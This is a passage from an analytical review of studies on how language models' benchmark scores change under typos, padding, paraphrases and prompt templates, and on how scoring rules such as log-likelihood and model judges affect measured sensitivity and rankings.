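Claude's worst word-level loss was 6.5 points, caused by runs of spaces, and GPT-5's was 9.3, caused by typing errors. Each is the largest of six measured losses, so it probably overstates the true loss a little. Averaged over all six word-level changes, the loss was 3.2 points for Claude and 5.5 for GPT-5. Results also varied a lot between benchmarks. When Romanou and colleagues drew random sets from the six benchmarks, the 95% interval for the worst loss ran from 4.2 to 10.1 points for Claude and from 4.1 to 17.2 for GPT-5.

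Padding hardly affected GPT-5's score, but ten of the other twelve perturbations each lowered it by 3.5 to 5.7 points. These ten included adding spaces around punctuation, adding a persona and paraphrasing. It would be surprising if such different edits did almost equal harm. An unnoticed difference between the runs could also have lowered the scores, and a second run on the original questions would help to rule this out.

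Both commercial models have since had successors. Romanou and colleagues ran the August 2025 version of GPT-5 at its minimal setting, which allows very little reasoning before an answer. The losses therefore don't show how GPT-5 would do at a higher setting.

Perturbations can also change how models rank. Romanou and colleagues ranked six open models on each benchmark before and after each perturbation, and the order changed in 63% of cases. This count includes swaps between nearly tied models. In one set of results, three of the six models have average scores between 46.9% and 48.7%, so even a trivial change could reorder them.

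Rank correlations show the size of the changes better. With six models, swapping two neighbours lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.94. Spaces around punctuation gave an average of 0.91, so the order stayed nearly the same. Padding with line breaks gave 0.63 and padding with quotation marks 0.67. Both values are close to what results if the best model drops to fourth place and the next three each move up one.

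Two of the open models were also tested with the changes applied at several strengths. Their accuracy fell almost steadily as the number of typing errors grew, much as image recognition accuracy falls when images get blurrier. With padding, more spaces or line breaks made little difference or moved the score up and down, while larger numbers of quotation marks caused sharp losses. Severity levels therefore make sense for typing errors, but hardly for padding.

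Combining perturbations usually lowered performance further. On MMLU, some pairs lowered the accuracy of Qwen3-8B by up to about 45%, and applying the same two perturbations in a different order could have quite different effects. Tests of single perturbations may therefore underestimate the harm from text with several faults.

Letting the model write out its reasoning (chain of thought) helped only a little. Romanou and colleagues tested this with Claude Opus 4.5 on questions with typing errors, deleted stop words and runs of spaces. Claude lost 2.79 points without written reasoning and 2.38 points with it. GPT-5, which graded the reasoning, also rated it 2 to 3 points lower out of 100 when the question contained such faults. The faults seem to make the reasoning itself worse, which may be why writing it out recovers so little of the loss.

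### How scoring rules can create sensitivity

Hua and colleagues kept the questions the same and varied the template, the fixed wording that surrounds every question. They tested seven models, including Gemma-2-9B, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, on six benchmarks with 12 templates each. On the multiple-choice benchmarks, the templates differ in their instructions, option labels (letters or numbers) and answer format. One calls for the sentence "I have chosen option [choice]", while another ends with "Response:".

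They scored the results in two ways. The first used fixed rules that were common at the time. For multiple-choice questions with the open models, this was log-likelihood scoring, in which a program computes how probable each option is as the next piece of text and takes the most probable one as the model's choice, without the model writing an answer. This can easily fail if the template leads the model to start its answer in another way. If the model is about to write "I have chosen option B", the most probable next word is "I", and the tiny probabilities of the bare letters may not reflect its choice.

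Rules for scoring free-form answers can fail too. On NarrativeQA, a set of questions about stories, a program compares the words in the model's answer with those in a reference answer. "Fifty years" gets only half credit if the reference is "50 years".

For the second method, another language model read the full answer and judged whether it matched the reference. On ARC-Challenge, the harder part of ARC, this cut the standard deviation of Gemma-2's accuracy over the 12 templates from 0.28 to 0.005, or from 28 points to half a point. Under the fixed rules its accuracy had ranged from 25% to 90%. (Hua and colleagues also give a range of 17 points under the judge, but 12 scores with a standard deviation of half a point can't differ by more than about 2.5 points.)

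The model rankings also became more stable. The next table shows the average rank correlation between templates. For the last column, people graded one model's answers to 50 questions per benchmark under all 12 templates.

| Benchmark | Models ranked | Agreement, fixed rules | Agreement, model judge | Questions with the same result under all templates (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 4 | 0.30 | 0.92 | 86 |
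| OpenbookQA (school science) | 4 | 0.42 | 0.74 | 80 |
| GPQA Diamond | 4 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 52 |
| NarrativeQA | 4 | 0.59 | 0.87 | 66 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 7 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 68 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 7 | no fixed rules | 0.81 | 88 |

The largest improvement was on ARC-Challenge. On GPQA, agreement reached only 0.50, so the choice of template still affected which of the four models came first. On MATH, the judge made no difference because the fixed rules already recognised different ways of writing the same expression. A careful program can therefore do as well as a model judge if the answers have a regular form.

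The judge is unlikely to have produced stable scores just by being too lenient, because its verdicts mostly matched the human grades. A second judge from another company also gave almost the same results on ARC-Challenge. Using the judge also made scores more stable for an older model, Llama-2-7B, cutting the standard deviation from 14 points to 2.

However, 27% of the questions across the six benchmarks were answered correctly under some templates and incorrectly under others. On ARC-Challenge the share was 14%, even though the average scores hardly moved. A question counts toward the 27% even if only one of its 12 results differs from the rest, and in that case two randomly chosen templates give different results only one time in six. On NarrativeQA, the graders disagreed fairly often, so some of the changes there may come from the grading.

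Hua and colleagues conclude that prompt sensitivity is largely an artefact of scoring. Their evidence supports this for average scores under different templates. But wording can still determine whether a model answers an individual question correctly, especially if the question is hard.

### How Brittlebench reads the answers

Romanou and colleagues also score answers by fixed rules, but their main text and appendix describe these rules differently. According to the main text, they used log-likelihood scoring for the open models and told the commercial models to reply with only a letter. According to the appendix, a model may reason freely but must then put its letter inside an answer tag. A filter reads only the tag, so a correct answer outside it counts as an error. Hua and colleagues had criticised both kinds of rule.

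The article also contains two sets of results for the open models, which probably come from the two methods. These are the average accuracies on the original questions:

| Model | First set (%) | Second set (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 58.4 | 66.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 56.2 | 64.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 54.8 | 81.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 48.7 | 78.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 47.6 | 75.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.9 | 43.5 |

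In the first set, the two large Llama models rank highest. In the second, all three Qwen models beat them, including one with only 4 billion parameters. The rank correlation between the two sets is 0.14, compared with 0.63 for the most disruptive perturbation. These figures aren't strictly comparable, because the 0.63 is an average over separate benchmarks, and the second method probably also let the models reason. Still, how the answers were collected and read seems to have affected this ranking more than any typing error or stray space did.

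The GSM8K results are another warning sign. Romanou and colleagues report an accuracy of only 53.8% for Llama-3.3-70B on the original problems. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports 95% for the same model on 100 of the problems. Much of this gap probably comes from the prompt or from answers that the scoring program failed to read. Adding context such as a persona raised the model's score in Brittlebench by 11.8 points. A persona is unlikely to improve a model's arithmetic that much, but it could easily change how the model writes its final answer.

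Part of Claude's loss from word-level changes may have the same cause. In their experiment on written reasoning, Romanou and colleagues left out every question for which their program couldn't extract an answer. With those questions left out, Claude lost 2.8 points when it answered without written reasoning, compared with an average of 5.1 points for the same three perturbations in the main results. Unreadable answers could therefore account for almost half of the loss, although the two averages may also weight the benchmarks differently. Leaving these questions out could also hide real failures, for example if a garbled question confuses the model so much that it never settles on an answer.

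Whether an unreadable answer should count as an error depends on how the output is used. A missing tag can stop the whole process if another program reads the output, but a person would hardly notice it. Romanou and colleagues could separate the two cases by having a model judge rescore their outputs, as Hua and colleagues did.

The two studies mostly agree on paraphrases. In Brittlebench, rewording the question lowered Claude's score by at most 0.4 points and the open models' scores by at most 1.2 points when the prompt contained no solved examples. Some models improved. GPT-5 was the exception, losing about 5 points. GPT-4o wrote these paraphrases, and Romanou and colleagues suggest that its standard phrasing may have made some questions easier, so real users' rewordings could lower scores more.

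The disagreement is mainly about typing errors and other damage to the words of a question. Hua and colleagues didn't test this kind of damage, so their results can't show that the performance losses it causes are artefacts.

Solved examples in the prompt might reduce formatting problems, because they show the model what an answer should look like. Zhuo and colleagues found that even a single example made models noticeably less sensitive to the template. In Brittlebench, rankings were generally more stable with examples, but the drop in Qwen3-8B's score from padding with quotation marks grew from 16.5 to 27.3 points.

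### Typing errors in later models

Zhu and colleagues tested GPT-5.4, which is newer than either commercial model in Brittlebench, on four benchmarks of reading, common sense and school mathematics. They altered 10% of the words, changing only one character in each. One perturbation replaces a letter with its neighbour on the keyboard, and another swaps two adjacent letters. The table shows the average accuracy on the original text and the loss in percentage points.

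| Model | Original accuracy (%) | Neighbouring key (pp) | Swapped letters (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.8 | 8.0 | 6.0 |
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | 90.8 | 9.3 | 5.0 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 90.5 | 14.7 | 8.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 86.9 | 13.7 | 16.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.6 | 14.6 | 15.7 |

GPT-5.4 was about as sensitive to wrong-key typos as GPT-4o, a model from 2024, so these results show no sign that the problem is disappearing. For the four small models in the study, which include the last two in the table, accuracy fell steadily as the share of words with errors rose. Their average accuracy dropped from 74% on the original text to below 40% when 30% of the words had an error.

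Filler such as "um" and "you know" is a useful control in the study because it makes a prompt longer but leaves its words intact. It barely changed the accuracy of the small models, so the scoring rules didn't fail at every small change to the text. Zhu and colleagues attribute the losses in accuracy to the way models split text into tokens, which are common words or parts of words. A typing error can break a familiar word into rare fragments. However, character mix-ups like those a text scanner makes broke up even more words and hardly lowered accuracy, so the number of fragments alone can't explain the losses.

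Some of the loss in mathematics probably comes from damaged questions. If the software swaps the digits of 48, the problem now contains a readable 84 and has a different right answer, but the benchmark still uses the old answer. Zhu and colleagues found that when swapped characters affected a number, the small models went from right to wrong 77% of the time, compared with 33% when no number was affected. They point out that nobody could recover the original number from the altered text. Such cases should therefore not count as failures of robustness. The 33% still suggests a real weakness, because those problems kept their numbers. Romanou and colleagues, in contrast, kept their typing errors out of equations and mathematical expressions.

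It is unclear whether reasoning helps against typing errors. GPT-5.4 lost 5.4 points more from wrong keys with reasoning than without it, but the test used only 100 questions per benchmark, and the margin of error for the difference is about 5 points. *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations* (2025) found the opposite for DeepSeek and large Qwen3 models. At the paper's lightest typo setting, the reasoning version of Qwen3-235B scored 68.4% and the ordinary version 50.3%. Claude's small gain from chain of thought lies between these two results. The effect may depend on the model and the task.

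Correcting the text first doesn't reliably help either. In small tests with Llama-3.1-8B, a spelling checker recovered 30% of the accuracy lost to wrong-key typos on reading questions, but it made results worse when letters were in the wrong order, because it sometimes substituted the wrong word. When the model rewrote the whole prompt, its accuracy on the reading questions fell from 73% to 13%, because it also rewrote the passage that contained the answers.

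### Do the scores predict results on real user text?

No published study seems to compare models' scores on artificially perturbed text with their performance on real user messages. *State of What Art?* (2024), an early call to test models with several prompts, raises the possibility that testing with a single prompt partly explains why some models seem less accurate in practice than their benchmark scores imply. But this explanation concerns the wording of instructions rather than typing errors.

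Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the errors they test are synthetic. Real errors may follow other patterns. People tend to repeat certain misspellings, which models may have seen many times in web text, while a program that inserts errors at random also produces ones that almost nobody makes. Autocorrect on phones can also turn typos into real but unintended words, which pose a different problem for a model than misspelled words do. Taori and colleagues mention a study of misspelled words that found limited transfer, which is another reason to doubt that results on synthetic errors apply to real ones.

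A direct test would need real questions with their original errors, a corrected version of each, and the right answers. Researchers could then run many models on both versions and on artificially damaged copies of the corrected text. The comparison would have to adjust for each model's accuracy on the corrected questions, as effective robustness does for images. Until someone does this, a loss of 9 points in Brittlebench is evidence of how a model reacts to typing errors generated by one program. The loss with real users' errors could be much larger or smaller.
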